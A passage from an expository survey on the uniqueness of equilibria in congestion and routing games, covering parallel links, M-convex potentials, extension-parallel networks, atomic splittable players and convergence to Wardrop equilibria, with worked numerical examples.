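| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

With three drivers, the only equilibrium has two on road 1 and one on road 2. With four, there are three equilibria, because the fourth driver's travel time would be 6 on any of the roads. With six, there is again only one equilibrium, with loads of 3, 2 and 1.

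*A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games* (Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad, 2011) turns this pattern into a formula. The equilibrium loads for n drivers are exactly those given by choosing the n smallest entries of the table, filling each column from the top. If no two entries are equal, only one choice is possible, so the loads are unique.

Rosenthal's potential is the sum of the chosen entries, so every equilibrium on parallel links minimises it. With four drivers, the potential is 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 15 at all three equilibria.

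Small changes in costs break the ties. If road 2 cost 3.1 times its load and road 3 cost 6.1 times its load, four drivers would have only one set of equilibrium loads. But the ties remain when roads are identical by design. Twelve drivers on eight identical roads have 70 sets of equilibrium loads, which differ only in which four roads carry two drivers. If costs can stay level as traffic grows, a road's load can also differ by more than one driver between equilibria. On the two earlier roads that take ten minutes with up to six units of traffic, ten drivers can split 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4 in equilibrium.

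The equilibria of the three-node network do not depend on ties. In the earlier example with four equilibria, any player who switches routes from one of them raises their own cost by at least 0.1.

### The exchange rule

If all players have the same origin and destination, we can describe a state by the number of players on each route. A player who switches routes moves one unit from one route's count to another's. Since every player may take every route, any such move is possible as long as the first route has a player on it. The pure equilibria are therefore the states from which no such move lowers the potential.

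Kazuo Murota introduced a class of functions in 1996 for which this condition guarantees a global minimum. A function f of the counts is M-convex if it satisfies the following exchange rule. For any two states x and y, and any route u with more players in x than in y, there is a route v with fewer players in x than in y such that

f(x) + f(y) ≥ f(x after one player moves from u to v) + f(y after one player moves from v to u).

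Both moves bring the two states closer together. For an ordinary convex function, moving two points towards each other by equal amounts along the line between them never raises the sum of its values at those points. The exchange rule requires the same when the moves are whole units, with a suitable choice of v.

To see why a local minimum is global, let x be a state from which no swap lowers f, and let y be the global minimum closest to x. If x and y differ, the rule applies to them. The swap from x does not lower f, so the swap from y cannot raise it. The swap from y therefore leads to another global minimum closer to x, which contradicts the choice of y. So x and y are the same state, and x is a global minimum.

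### Extension-parallel networks

We can build an extension-parallel network from single links using two operations. One is to add a link in series at either the origin or the destination end of an existing network. The other is to place two such networks side by side and join them at both ends. For example, we can put two roads from M to T side by side, add a road from S to M in front of them, and place a direct road from S to T alongside.

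Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues showed in *Congestion Games Viewed from M-convexity* that the potential on an extension-parallel network is M-convex in the route counts if costs never fall with load. They use the fact that, for any two links, either no route uses both or every route that uses one also uses the other. This holds because networks placed in parallel share no routes, and a link added in series lies on every route of the network it extends. The network from S to T through M, with a north and a south road on each half, is not extension-parallel. One route takes both north roads, but each north road is also on a route that doesn't use the other.

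The nesting provides a suitable route v for the exchange rule. Starting from u, we look at larger and larger sets until we reach one that does not have more players in x than in y. Such a set exists because both states have the same total number of players. Some other part of this set must have fewer players in x than in y, and we can follow such parts down to a single route v. The swap then moves the two loads closer together on every link it affects, and since costs never fall with load, the sum of the potentials cannot rise.

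If costs strictly rise and the loads of two states differ by two or more on some link, then some swap affecting that link strictly lowers the sum of their potentials. This is impossible if both states minimize the potential. The loads at two equilibria therefore differ by at most one player per link, as on parallel links. If they differ at all, some player must be indifferent between two routes.

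Players also reach an equilibrium quickly on these networks. Fotakis (2009), in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, proved that if n players take turns switching to their best route, they need at most n moves. Each player moves at most once, because a player already on a best route has no reason to leave it when another player switches to theirs. Suppose four drivers all start on road 3 of the earlier example. The first moves to road 1, the second to road 2 and the third to road 1. The fourth, now alone on road 3, would have a cost of 6 on any road, so they stay.

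Fujishige and colleagues attribute this speed to M-convexity, since the players' moves amount to a greedy algorithm for minimising the potential. They also prove a converse for functions on whole-number points that can be extended to an ordinary convex function. If the greedy algorithm finds a minimum of such a function whatever fixed charge we add to each route, the function must be M-convex.

### One origin and one destination are not enough

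Fotakis also gives an example in which three drivers have the same start and destination, but the equilibria have different potentials. The trip has three stages in a row, each with two parallel roads whose cost equals their load. A bypass skips all three stages and costs 5 for a single driver. In one equilibrium, one driver takes the bypass and the other two use separate roads at every stage. Their costs are 5, 3 and 3, and the potential is 11. In another, nobody takes the bypass. Two drivers share a road at each stage, and each driver is alone on a road at one stage. Each driver's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the potential is 12.

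A driver in the second equilibrium would also have a cost of 5 after switching to the bypass, but the existence of two equilibria does not depend on this tie. If the bypass had a cost of 5.5 and the costs of the three shared roads were 2 per cent lower, both equilibria would remain, and any driver who switched routes in either one would have a higher cost.

The second equilibrium depends on how the drivers combine the roads, even though the potential depends only on the loads. If one driver used all three shared roads, the loads could be the same, but that driver would have a cost of 6 and would switch to the bypass. This kind of equilibrium cannot occur on an extension-parallel network, because if every link of a route carries traffic, some driver uses the whole route.

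Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, clarify which part of the uniqueness proof still works in such games. The fluid proof adds up the effects of tiny shifts of traffic. Kleer and Schäfer show that in several classes of games, including all network games with a single origin, the difference between two sets of loads can be broken into unit changes, each of which adds one player to some links and removes one from others. Each unit change is feasible by itself and only moves loads from the first set towards the second. Since costs never fall with load, if no unit change lowers the potential, no other set of loads has a lower potential.

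However, a unit change in the loads may require several players to move. In the bypass example, the change that lowers the potential takes one driver off each of the three shared roads and puts one on the bypass, but no driver uses all three. Fotakis proves that each unit change on an extension-parallel network replaces one stretch of road with another between the same two points, and that a single player can make it.

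Some networks that are not extension-parallel also guarantee that every equilibrium minimises the potential. The network without the bypass is one, because drivers choose a road at each stage independently, which makes each stage a separate game on parallel links. A narrower class guarantees a strong equilibrium, from which no group of players can switch in a way that benefits all its members. Holzman and Law-yone (2003) found in *Network structure and strong equilibrium in route selection games* that, for players with the same endpoints and costs that never fall with load, this class is exactly the extension-parallel networks.

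Drivers may gain by coordinating even when the equilibrium loads are unique and minimise the potential. Suppose two drivers make a trip with two halves. On each half, the north road has a cost of 0 for a lone driver and 3 each for two, while the south road has a cost of 4 for a lone driver and 5 each for two. In the only equilibrium, both drivers go north on both halves, for a total cost of 6 each. If they took turns going south, one on each half, each would have a total cost of 4.

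When players share both endpoints, *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2016) gives an efficient algorithm for computing a minimum of the potential, even outside the extension-parallel class. The algorithm finds the loads that minimize the potential, then divides them into individual routes. Kleer and Schäfer do the same for players with one origin and several destinations. They also extend a bound that Fotakis proved for players with common endpoints, which limits the total cost at a minimum of the potential to 4/3 of the lowest possible when costs are affine with non-negative coefficients. On an extension-parallel network with common endpoints, every equilibrium is such a minimum, so the bound covers all of them. In the bypass example it covers only the better equilibrium, since the total cost at the other is 15/11, or about 1.36, times the lowest possible.

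### Players with different origins

Different origins can create extra equilibria even on an extension-parallel network. Take the earlier network with a direct road from S to T and two roads from M to T. Driver X travels from S to T, and driver Y from M to T. The road from S to M costs 1, and the direct road costs 2.5. From M, road 1 costs 1 for one driver and 3 each for two, while road 2 costs 2 for one and 4 each for two. There are two equilibria:

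| Driver X | Driver Y | Cost to X | Cost to Y | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct road | road 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| through M on road 1 | road 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Any switch by one driver would raise that driver's cost, so neither equilibrium depends on a tie. To change the loads in the lower row to those in the upper row, a driver would have to switch from the route through M on road 2 to the direct road. If both drivers started at S, the one on road 2 would have a cost of 3 and would make this switch. But that driver is Y, who starts at M and cannot use the direct road.

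The two drivers would not agree to move from one equilibrium to the other, because one of them would be worse off. Holzman and Monderer (2014) prove in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* that on extension-parallel networks with costs that never fall with load, every pure equilibrium is strong, even if players have different origins and destinations. Equilibria can still have different loads, as the example shows.

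In the three-node network with a = 1, b = 7 and N = 10, the equilibria (3, 3) and (2, 2) have potentials of 2.1 and 1.0, which add up to 3.1. At (3, 3), one more connection from A takes the detour than at (2, 2), and one fewer takes the direct link. If we move one connection from A off the detour at (3, 3) and one onto it at (2, 2), we get (2, 3) and (3, 2), each with a potential of 2.2. The sum rises to 4.4, so the exchange rule fails.

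The rule fails for this pair because a connection that starts at A cannot use B's route. It would hold if connections could change their origin, so that a connection on A's detour at (3, 3) could move to B's direct link, and the reverse could happen at (2, 2). In both resulting states, the crossing link would carry five connections and each direct link would carry ten. The potential would be 1.5 in each state, for a sum of 3.0.

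### Ui's larger midpoint property

Ui's larger midpoint property is a condition that can also cover games whose players have different options. It applies to functions on a grid of whole numbers, such as the pairs (p, q). With the signs reversed so that players minimise, it compares any two points that are two unit steps apart with the points one step from both. If the two end points have different potentials, at least one point in between must have a lower potential than the higher of the two. If they have equal potentials, at least one point in between must have a potential no higher than theirs.

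If it holds, every local minimum under one-unit steps is global. From a local minimum x, we can take a shortest path to any other point y, moving to the lowest available point at each step. The potential does not fall at the first step, because x is a local minimum. If the potential has not fallen at one step, it cannot fall at the next, because the point between the two steps is the lowest of those halfway between its neighbours on the path, and by the property it cannot be higher than both of them. The potential therefore never falls along the path, so y is no lower than x.

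The three-node network fails this test between (3, 3) and (2, 2) because both points in between, (2, 3) and (3, 2), have a potential of 2.2, which is higher than at either end. For general a and b, the strictest requirement comes from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The potential is (a + b)/N at the points in between and 3a/N at (1, 1), so the property requires b < 2a. The network has only one equilibrium exactly when this condition holds.

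The property is sufficient but not necessary, and whether it holds can depend on how we describe the game. In the earlier example of two drivers on identical roads, the potential is 2 if they take different roads and 3 if they share one. If we record each driver's choice separately, the property fails because the drivers share a road in both states between "north, south" and "south, north". If we record only the number of drivers on the north road, the property holds because the potentials for 0, 1 and 2 drivers are 3, 2 and 3.

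If b is at least a/2, the potential of the three-node network is L♮-convex, which is another form of discrete convexity in Murota's theory. A point is a global minimum of an L♮-convex function if the function does not fall when we raise or lower every coordinate in any set by one. At (3, 3), lowering both coordinates reduces the potential from 2.1 to 1.0, but this requires one connection from each origin to move at the same time.

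A common origin does not guarantee unique equilibrium loads if the destinations differ. Reversing every link in the three-node network gives it one origin, C, and two destinations, A and B, but leaves the costs and equilibria unchanged. Rosenthal's two travellers, who leave A for different destinations, also have an equilibrium that does not minimise the potential. When both origins and destinations can differ, even finding one pure equilibrium is hard. Del Pia and colleagues note that this problem is PLS-complete even with linear costs, which means it is as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems, and researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm.

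Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, uses exchange properties to bound how far apart equilibria can be when players have different options. The players send their traffic in packets of a common size k, and costs are affine with positive slopes. If each player's choices have a suitable exchange structure, as when a player divides packets among parallel links, the loads on any link at two equilibria differ by at most a constant times nm²k for n players and m links, regardless of the slopes. The bound is informative when a few players each send many small packets, but not when every player has only one packet, because the total traffic is then only nk.

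## Divisible traffic with and without a shared convex potential

The three-node network gained extra equilibria when its connections became indivisible, but divisible traffic doesn't always guarantee a single equilibrium. Splitting players can divide their traffic, so their sets of choices have no gaps. If they share a strictly convex potential, they have one equilibrium. Otherwise, whether they have one equilibrium depends on the network and on how sharply the link costs curve.

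### The marginal cost of a splitting player

Suppose a link costs c(L) per unit of traffic at load L, and a player sends u units over it, at a total cost of u·c(L). If the player adds a small amount ε, the new traffic costs c(L) per unit, and the cost of each of the u units already there rises by ε times the slope c′(L). The player's marginal cost is therefore

c(L) + u·c′(L),

the link cost plus the player's own load times the slope of the cost. At an equilibrium, a player's marginal cost is the same on every route the player uses, and no lower on any other route. If link costs are convex, this condition is also sufficient.

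Two players on the same link usually have different marginal costs. If the link's cost per unit equals its load, and the players send 6 and 2 units over it, every unit has a cost of 8, but the players' marginal costs are 14 and 10. A non-atomic driver would consider only the cost of 8.

In the earlier example with two roads and ten units of traffic, a fluid puts all ten units on road 1. A single player who controls all ten puts five there, which is the efficient split. If two players control five units each, each puts 3⅓ on road 1, because their marginal cost there is then 6⅔ + 3⅓ = 10, the same as on road 2.

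### One controller at each origin

Altman and Touati also study the three-node network with one decision-maker at each origin, who routes all N connections that start there. First, let these controllers split their traffic freely. If A sends a fraction x over the detour and B a fraction y, A's average cost per connection is

(1 − x)·b(1 − x + y) + x·[a(x + y) + b(1 + x − y)] = b − bx + by + (a − 2b)xy + (a + 2b)x².

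B's cost is the same with x and y exchanged. A's choice affects only the terms that contain x, and B's choice affects only those that contain y. One function contains both sets of terms:

P(x, y) = (a − 2b)xy + (a + 2b)(x² + y²) − b(x + y).

When one controller changes its choice, P changes by exactly as much as that controller's cost, so P is a potential. Its curvature is 3a + 2b along the diagonal, where x and y rise together, and a + 6b across it. Both are positive, so P is strictly convex and the proof from a convex potential gives one equilibrium. Setting the slopes to zero gives

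x = y = b/(3a + 2b).

The fluid never takes the detour, but the controllers send some of their connections along it. If nobody took the detour, A's marginal cost would be 2b on the direct link, where extra traffic slows all of A's other connections, and only b on the detour, where A has no other traffic to slow. The same holds for B, so each controller moves some connections to the other's link. With a = 1 and b = 3, each sends a third of its connections by the detour, at an average cost of about 3.22 instead of 3.

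The total cost is 1 + 2ab/(3a + 2b)² times the lowest possible. Altman and Touati's formula has ab in place of 2ab because they count only half the cost of crossing. The ratio is at most 13/12, and it reaches that value when b = 1.5a.

### Controllers who cannot split a connection

Now suppose that each controller can route its connections separately but cannot split any of them. P is still a potential, but only at multiples of 1/N. With a = 1, b = 3 and N = 4, the values of 16P are:

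| Detours from A | 0 from B | 1 from B | 2 from B | 3 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 4 | 27 |
| 1 | −5 | −15 | −11 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | −11 | −12 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Sending all four connections over the detour is never a best reply, so the table omits it. A state is an equilibrium if its value is the lowest in both its row and its column. Two states qualify. In one, each origin sends ¼ of its connections over the detour, and in the other, each sends ½. If the controllers could split connections, they would choose ⅓, which lies between the two.

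The average cost is 3.125 at the first of these equilibria and 3.5 at the second. At the second, both controllers would gain if each brought one connection back, but neither gains by doing so alone. Both controllers do better at the first than at the equilibrium with divisible traffic, because there is less crossing.

Altman and Touati prove that if a is less than 2b, both controllers send the same number of connections over the detour at every equilibrium. Comparing P at neighbouring points shows that sending p connections from each origin over the detour is an equilibrium exactly when p is within (a + 2b)/(3a + 2b) of bN/(3a + 2b). In the example, p must be within 7/9 of 4/3, which allows 1 and 2. The permitted distance is always between ½ and 1, so there are one or two equilibria. With the same costs, the equilibria would be p = 0 and p = 1 if each connection decided for itself.

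The term (a − 2b)xy determines how the controllers react to each other. If a is less than 2b, more detours from B make detours more attractive to A. If a equals 2b, the term disappears, and each controller's best fraction is ⅛ whatever the other does. With N = 12, that is 1.5 connections, so one connection and two connections are equally good for each controller. This gives four equilibria, the most that Altman and Touati find, and two of them are asymmetric.

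If a is greater than 2b, detours from one origin make detours from the other less attractive, and the game may have only asymmetric equilibria. For example, with a = 10, b = 2 and N = 26, the best reply to one detour is two, and the best reply to two is one. The game then has two equilibria, which differ only in which controller sends two detours and which sends one.

### Why curved costs have no potential

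The controllers share a potential because the link costs are proportional to the load. More generally, if all players have the same affine cost αL + β on a link, the potential for indivisible players of unequal size still works when the amounts players send on the link replace their sizes. Its slope with respect to a player's amount u on the link is αL + β + αu, which is that player's marginal cost. If every α is positive, the squared amounts in the potential make it strictly convex in the players' individual link loads, so these loads are unique at equilibrium.

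For curved costs, a shared potential usually does not exist, because the players affect each other's marginal costs unequally. On a single link, player 1's marginal cost rises with player 2's amount at the rate c′(L) + u₁c″(L), and player 2's rises with player 1's amount at the rate c′(L) + u₂c″(L). If the cost is the square of the load and the players send 6 and 2 units, these rates are 28 and 20. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) notes that even with quadratic costs, a potential does not exist in general.

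The uniqueness proof for non-atomic traffic adds up the effects of many small shifts of traffic on one function, the potential. Atomic players who can split their traffic can also make small shifts, but without a potential, each player's shifts change a different function, and the sum of the effects no longer shows that any player could gain. A uniqueness proof then has to use the structure of the network or the form of the cost functions.

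### Parallel links

Orda, Rom and Shimkin proved in 1993 that players who can split their traffic over parallel links have only one equilibrium if costs are convex and strictly increase with load. The proof compares the choices of a single player. Shimkin's *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* covers this result and many of the later ones.

Suppose there are two equilibria, X and Y, with different loads. The links with higher load in Y together carry more traffic in Y than in X, so at least one player sends more over these links in Y and less over the others. On one of these links, e, both the load and that player's own amount are higher in Y. On one of the others, f, the player's amount is lower and the load is no higher. Since c′ never falls as the load rises, the player's marginal cost in Y is higher than in X on e and lower on f.

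The player uses f in X and e in Y. Writing m for the player's marginal cost, we get

m(f in Y) < m(f in X) ≤ m(e in X) < m(e in Y) ≤ m(f in Y),

which is impossible. If the loads are the same in X and Y but some player's amounts differ, we reach a similar contradiction. The argument concerns one player at a time, so it also works if the players have different costs on the same link.

### Polymatroids and packets

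In November 2026, Harks extended the uniqueness result for parallel links to players whose choices form a polymatroid. A polymatroid limits how much a player may put on each set of links, and the player's loads add up to a fixed total. Adding a link to a set raises the limit by no more than adding it to any smaller set inside it. For example, a player might have to spread ten units over three links, with at most six on link 1 and at most eight on links 1 and 2 together. On parallel links, only the total is limited.

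These limits can block the move from f to e in the proof, which needs a change that is possible at one equilibrium and whose reverse is possible at the other. This change may have to involve more than two links. Harks gives an example with a player who must connect four points with a tree of three links. One tree has the links 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4, and the other has 1–4, 2–3 and 3–4. Suppose the first tree must exchange 1–3 or 2–4 for 1–4 or 2–3, while the second makes the reverse exchange. Exchanging one link for another always creates a loop in one of the trees, but exchanging both links at once leaves two trees.

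Theorems about such structures guarantee that a suitable exchange of several links exists. On each link in the exchange, the player's marginal cost differs between the two equilibria in the direction the proof requires. The equilibrium is therefore unique for any smooth, convex and strictly rising costs, even if players have different costs on the same link. This result settled a question that Harks and Timmermans left open in 2018.

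If players can send traffic only in packets of size k, there can again be several equilibria. The bound on how far apart they can be has a counterpart for their distance from the equilibrium with divisible traffic. For n players and m links, affine costs with positive slopes, and limits that are all multiples of k, Harks proves that the load on any link differs from its load at the divisible equilibrium by at most

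nm(m + 1)k/2.

With two players and three links, this is 12k, or 0.12 units if a packet is a hundredth of a unit. The three-node network is not a polymatroid game, because the detour uses two links and the direct route only one. But at every equilibrium with whole connections, the number of connections each controller detours differs by at most one from the number it detours with divisible traffic.

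### A network where splitting players have two equilibria

On general networks, splitting players can have several equilibria even if they all have the same link costs. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues constructed the first examples in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, starting from the condition that no two equilibria can differ by an agreeing cycle. Going from one equilibrium to another, each player moves some traffic between routes, and these changes form cycles. A cycle is agreeing if, on every link in it, the total load does not change in the opposite direction to the player's own traffic. The argument for parallel links rules out agreeing cycles on any network, because the player would have moved traffic from links where its marginal cost fell to links where it rose.

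Bhaskar and colleagues therefore looked for changes without an agreeing cycle and then chose costs to fit them. In their smallest example, a large and a small player both travel from S to T. There is a direct link, and there are also two nodes, U and V, on the way. The routes and the amounts on them at the two equilibria are:

| Route | Large player, equilibrium 1 | Large player, equilibrium 2 | Small player, equilibrium 1 | Small player, equilibrium 2 |
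|---|---|---|---|---|
| S–U–T | 500 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| S–V–T | 500 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| S–V–U–T | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| direct | 425.4 | 417.4 | 185.4 | 190.4 |

From equilibrium 1 to equilibrium 2, the large player sends four more units over the links from S to V and from U to T, but the load on each falls by one because the small player sends five fewer. The small player sends five more units over the direct link, but that link's load falls by three. Every cycle in either player's changes includes one of these links, so there is no agreeing cycle.

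The costs have what Bhaskar and colleagues call an elbow, a load at which the slope changes abruptly. On the link from U to T, the cost rises by 0.17 per unit of load below 599.34 and by 0.55 above it. The load is 600 at equilibrium 1 and 599 at equilibrium 2, so the cost hardly changes, but the slope falls by more than two thirds and the large player's marginal cost on this link falls from 670 to 480. At equilibrium 1, the large player's marginal cost is 1,360 on each route it uses, and the small player's is 1,120. At equilibrium 2, they are about 1,170 and 1,041. Neither equilibrium lies exactly at an elbow, so smooth convex costs with the same values and slopes at the two equilibrium loads would have the same two equilibria.

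### Which networks guarantee one equilibrium

The example uses a network of four nodes with a link between every pair. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that two players who can split their traffic have a single equilibrium for all convex, strictly rising costs exactly when the network does not contain this pattern, even with extra nodes along its links. The players may have different origins and destinations. A three-node network cannot contain the pattern, so if the three-node network had a separate crossing link in each direction, its two controllers would have a single equilibrium for all such costs.

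The condition is stricter with three or more kinds of player. Richman and Shimkin showed in 2007 that, when all players share an origin and destination, a network guarantees one equilibrium for all such costs exactly when it is nearly parallel or a chain of nearly parallel networks. A nearly parallel network has one route, or two parallel routes, possibly with more paths added side by side between two points on them.

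One of the simplest networks outside this class has two stages, each with two parallel roads, and a bypass around both. Bhaskar and colleagues constructed a game on this network that has two equilibria. The game has 200 players of three kinds, and all players have the same link costs. Without the bypass, the network would be a chain of two parallel networks, and the equilibrium would be unique.

The network condition for players who can split their traffic differs from the one for indivisible players. Take a network with two direct roads from S to T, one road from S to M, and two roads from M to T. This network is extension-parallel, so if indivisible players of equal size share both endpoints and the same strictly rising costs, the loads at any two equilibria differ only because of ties. But it is not nearly parallel, and players who can split their traffic can have several equilibria on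 it if costs differ from player to player.

Shimkin reports that if all splitting players have the same origin, destination, amount of traffic and costs, the equilibrium is unique on any network and all players divide their traffic in the same way.

Multiple equilibria also make the games harder to analyse. *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* (Bhaskar and Lolakapuri, 2018) builds on the earlier examples to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given amount, so researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm for it.

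### How sharply the costs may curve

If the network can have any shape, uniqueness has to come from the costs. When players can split their traffic, Rosen's slope condition guarantees a unique equilibrium. It compares any two different flows, multiplies each player's change in marginal cost on each link by the change in the amount that player sends there, and requires the sum of these products to be positive. If the condition holds on each link separately, it holds for the whole network.

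In July 2026, Harks determined which costs satisfy this condition for all games with n splitting players. The marginal cost of a player alone on the link must strictly rise with its load, and at every load L,

L·c″(L) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)]·c′(L).

The factor in brackets is 6 for two players and 4 for three, and it approaches 2 as n grows. If the cost is a power of the load, the condition therefore limits the exponent to at most 7 with two players, 5 with three, and 3 if it must hold for every number of players.

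A steeper cost can violate the condition. Suppose three players share a link with cost L⁶/6, and player 1 sends the entire load of 1. If player 1 removes a small amount ε and the other two each add ε, the load rises by ε. Player 1's marginal cost then rises by about 5ε, because the higher load slows nearly all of that player's traffic on a steep part of the cost curve. The other two players' marginal costs rise by about 2ε each. Multiplying each player's change in traffic by the change in their marginal cost and adding the results gives about −5ε² + 2ε² + 2ε² = −ε², which is negative. With the cost L⁵/5, the sum would be zero.

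The limit is exact in the sense that if a cost violates it, we can construct an n-player network game with several equilibria by multiplying that cost by positive numbers and adding constants. For three players, Harks gives an example with polynomial costs of degree six. A particular game whose costs exceed the limit can still have only one equilibrium. The condition also depends on how heavily players use the links. Shimkin considers two players on links with queueing delays of 1/(C − L), where C is the link's capacity. A weighted version of Rosen's condition holds if the players' combined traffic is less than the capacity of every link, but it can fail if they could overload a link.

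The same limit also matters for whether players reach an equilibrium by gradual adjustment. In Frank–Wolfe dynamics, named after an optimisation method, each player continuously shifts traffic towards the choice that would cost least if current marginal costs stayed fixed. Harks shows that play approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point if all costs satisfy the limit. He also studies a version with a small penalty on large loads. If we can again scale costs and add constants, the limit is necessary for every such game to settle down. With degree-six costs and three players, even an arbitrarily small disturbance can drive play away from a resting point. On parallel links, resting points where every player uses every link are stable against small disturbances even when costs exceed the limit.

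### Drivers who mind congestion differently

Non-atomic drivers can also lack a shared potential, if some mind congestion more than others. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, gives an example on the two-stage network with a bypass. There are three groups of drivers, and each group can use the bypass or one particular combination of roads. The other roads are too expensive for them. The table shows the costs, with x standing for the fraction of all traffic on the road:

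| Group | Share of traffic | Bypass | Road in stage 1 | Road in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3/7 | 6x | south, 6/7 + 3x | north, 3x |
| II | 2/7 | 6x | south, 8x | south, x |
| III | 2/7 | 6x | north, x | north, 8x |

If group I takes the bypass and the other two groups take the roads, every driver has a cost of 18/7. If group I takes the roads and the others take the bypass, every driver has a cost of 24/7. Both are equilibria, because each driver's alternative has the same cost as their current route. The worse equilibrium persists because group I crowds the roads that groups II and III would otherwise use, while those two groups crowd the bypass.

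Every mixture of the two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and all drivers prefer those with more of group I on the bypass. Milchtaich's other example, on the network with two direct roads from S to T, does not depend on ties, because every driver strictly prefers their current route at both equilibria. The average cost is 2.10 at one equilibrium and 2.22 at the other, but group I is better off at the one with the higher average.

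Milchtaich proves that each driver's equilibrium cost is unique on nearly parallel networks and chains of them, for any strictly increasing costs the groups have. Every other network with one origin and one destination allows several equilibrium costs and contains a modified form of at least one of four small networks. Richman and Shimkin extend this classification to players who can split their traffic.

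Equilibrium loads are unique on every network if the groups' costs on each link differ only by constants, for example because some drivers mind a fixed toll more than others. Extra traffic then raises the cost by the same amount for everyone, so we can get a potential by adding to the usual areas each group's constant on each link times its traffic there. The added terms are linear, so the potential is still strictly convex in the loads.

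## How the equilibria merge as players become small

With a = 1 and b = 7, the three-node network has four equilibria when ten connections start at each origin: 0, 1, 2 or 3 connections from each origin take the detour. It also has four with a hundred connections per origin, and four with a thousand, because the limit on detours, b/(2a) = 3.5, does not depend on N. But three connections are 30 per cent of an origin's traffic in the first case and 0.3 per cent in the last. The table describes the equilibrium with the most detours, p = 3:

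| Connections per origin | Share on the detour | Cost of the detour | Cost of the direct link | Total cost relative to the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 7 | 1.026 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 7.06 | 7 | 1.00026 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 7.006 | 7 | 1.0000026 |

As N grows, the equilibria get closer together, but their number does not fall. If we count equilibria as different when different players take the detour, the number rises from 16,526 with ten connections per origin to more than 26 billion with a hundred. In every equilibrium with a hundred connections per origin, at most 3 per cent of the traffic takes the detour, so the fluid model's prediction that none does is nearly right.

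The own-load effect explains why the equilibria get closer together. If a tenth of each origin's traffic takes the detour, a connection that returns to its direct link saves 0.2 on the crossing for any N. With ten connections per origin, the own-load effect is 0.7, which is enough to keep them on the detour. With a hundred, it is only 0.07, less than the 0.2 saved by returning.

The potentials converge too. The potential of the game with whole connections, divided by N, is F(x, y) + (a/2N)(x + y), which is never more than a/N above the fluid potential F. Sandholm proved in 2001 that finite potential games can approach a continuous one in this way, but Cominetti and colleagues note that he did not address the equilibria. Convergence of the potentials alone would not prove that the equilibria converge. A single switch changes the scaled potential by an amount of order 1/N, so variations of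 that size could create equilibria far from the minimum, even though the variations vanish in the limit. A proof therefore has to use the costs that players face when they switch.

### A bound for small indivisible players

Let every player have size w, and let D be the total traffic. Suppose each link's cost rises by at least m > 0 and at most M per unit of load, and no route has more than K links. Let P be the fluid potential, even though the players are now indivisible.

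1. Every pure equilibrium is nearly a Wardrop equilibrium. A player who switches adds w to the load on each new link, which raises that link's cost by at most Mw. The own-load effect is therefore at most ε = KMw, so a route in use costs at most ε more than any alternative at the present loads.

2. Its potential is nearly the lowest possible. As in the uniqueness proof, we turn the equilibrium flow h into the Wardrop flow h* by moving traffic between routes. To first order, each unit moved lowers P by at most ε, and we never have to move more than D units. Since P is convex, P(h) is at most εD above P(h*).

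3. Because the potential is curved, a small excess means a small distance. Every link's cost rises at a rate of at least m, so P(h) exceeds P(h*) by at least m/2 times the sum of the squared differences in link loads. That sum is therefore at most 2εD/m.

The Euclidean distance between the two sets of loads is thus at most √(2KMDw/m). Making the players a quarter of the size halves this bound. The loads at every equilibrium of the same game are within the bound of the Wardrop loads, so the loads at any two equilibria are at most twice the bound apart.

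Cominetti and colleagues remove the factor 2 by comparing link costs directly instead of using the potential. They multiply each link's difference in cost between the two flows by its difference in load, and add up the results. The sum is at least m times the squared distance between the flows, and the two equilibrium conditions imply that it is below εD.

In the three-node network with a = 1 and b = 7, D is 2, w is 1/N and m is 1. A connection that joins the detour adds load to two links, with slopes 1 and 7, so we can take ε = 8/N. The bound is then 4/√N, or 1.26, 0.4 and 0.13 for the three rows of the table. The true distance shrinks much faster, as 6/N, and is 0.6, 0.06 and 0.006 for the same rows.

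The bound is loose because the second step allows for moving all the traffic. In this network, only the connections on the detour have to move to reach the Wardrop flow. If δ is the load on the crossing link, they amount to δ units, and each would save at most b/N by the equilibrium condition. The direct links carry the same loads in both flows, so the comparison of costs reduces to

aδ² ≤ (b/N)δ.

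Dividing by δ gives δ ≤ b/(aN). Since δ = 2p/N, this is p ≤ b/(2a), the exact limit on the number of detours.

The same refinement works on any fixed network with these costs. If the network has zero redundancy, the loads determine the route flows, so the amount of traffic we have to move is at most a constant times the distance between the loads. Hoffman's bound, a standard result about linear inequalities, extends this to networks with redundancy if we choose the nearest of the Wardrop route flows. Dividing by the distance, as we just divided by δ, shows that the loads at every pure equilibrium are within a constant times w of the Wardrop loads. This constant depends on the network and can be large.

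### Players of different sizes who may randomise

If players differ in size, a pure equilibrium may not exist, so a general result has to cover mixed equilibria. Cominetti and colleagues consider a sequence of games on one network whose link costs are continuous and never fall with load. They make three assumptions:

- the number of players grows without limit;
- the size of the largest player shrinks to zero;
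- the total traffic between each origin and destination approaches a fixed amount.

If we choose one mixed equilibrium from each game in the sequence, the expected flows are bounded, so a subsequence of them converges. The limit of any convergent subsequence is a Wardrop equilibrium of the non-atomic game, and the random actual flows converge to the same limit along that subsequence. If every link's cost strictly increases with its load, the Wardrop loads are unique, so the loads converge to them along the whole sequence, whichever equilibria we chose.

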